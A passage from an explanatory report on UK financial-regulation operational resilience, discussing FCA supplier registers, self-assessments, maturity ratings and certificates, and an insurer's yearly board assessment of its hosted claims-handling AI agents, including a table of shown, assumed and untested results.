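Firms must also submit a yearly register of their important suppliers. The FCA plans to use these registers to help identify suppliers that the Treasury should designate as critical to the financial system, according to the policy statement. Comparing many insurers' registers could show that most of the insurers depend on the same hosted model, provided each has identified the models built into the products it buys.

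### Self-assessments, ratings and certificates

British firms assess their own resilience every year. The FCA reviewed these assessments in March 2026 and reported good progress in every area of its rules. It also acknowledged that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyber attack or a major supplier's outage, the kind of event an insurer with hosted agents most needs to survive.

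Two years earlier, the FCA had found that some firms left services off their lists because customers could go to a competitor (FIN, *FCA publishes operational resilience tips*, 2024). The later review suggests that firms have become better at the method, but it is weaker evidence that their services have become harder to disrupt, because a self-assessment is the firm's own account of its preparations. A supervisor can use a self-assessment to check whether the reasoning is sound and the tests are recorded, but not whether the handlers' passwords work.

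Maturity ratings and certificates also don't measure how well a firm copes with real disruption. A rating scores how developed the firm's processes are, and a certificate confirms that an auditor found certain processes in place on a certain date. The FCA says many firms "demonstrate maturity in governance" but does not compare that maturity with how they performed in real disruptions. Mature firms may well recover faster, since an up-to-date map and rehearsed staff should help. But a firm can also earn a high rating for a well-kept runbook that its staff couldn't follow during an outage at night.

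In software development, the *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, which surveyed about 3,000 people in 2024, finds that how fast teams recover from failed releases correlates with other measures of their performance. These are survey answers about software teams, and they don't test whether a certificate predicts anything. Nash believes that companies which study their incidents closely gain an advantage, but admits having no data to prove it.

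A storm that hits many insurers at once would allow a proper comparison of certified and uncertified firms. If 80% of certified insurers and 60% of uncertified ones stayed within the same 48-hour limit, a study would need about 80 insurers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to control for wealth, because richer firms can more easily afford both certificates and spare handlers. Until such a study exists for its kind of service, the insurer should treat a certificate as evidence about the processes it covers, and check whether the auditor examined the agents.

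### The insurer's yearly assessment

The board needs one page that separates what tests and real events have shown from what the insurer assumes. The page gives each result's date and the system version that produced it. When the insurer changes something a result depends on, staff move the result from "shown" to "assumed" until they repeat the test.

In this example, the insurer ran its full drill on 1 September 2026, changed models on 20 November and wrote the assessment on 31 December.

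| Question | Shown | Assumed | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it decide emergencies within 48 hours in a storm? | Handlers kept up with three hours of storm referrals on 1 September | The new model refers no more than 30% of storm claims, and handlers keep their pace for five days | A storm that also cuts the handlers' power |
| Are no more than 2% of payments wrong? | The new model got 10 of 500 old storm claims wrong in November | The next storm's damage resembles the last one's | Claims that mix storm damage with an old leak |
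| Can staff stop the agents? | The last payment went out 12 minutes after the order on 1 September | The bank answers as quickly at night | A stop with both named managers absent |
| Can people take over? | Handlers decided all 200 emergencies in a one-day switch-off in April | The 36 reserves work at half speed | Five days without the agents during a storm |
| Can it lose its main supplier? | The second model handled 20 real claims a day all year | The second supplier has room for 600 claims a day | Both suppliers failing together |

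Below the table, the page lists the most serious open finding, the changes since the last drill, and any real breach of the tolerance. The board can judge progress by comparing the page with last year's. If the power-cut scenario moves from "not tested" to "shown", the insurer has learned something, even if the test went badly. Repeating the test after the repairs can show whether the service has improved.

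Next year, the board should prioritize the power cut over the loss of both suppliers. Half of the insurer's severe storms would cut power to some handlers, and a test requires little more than sending five people home for an afternoon.
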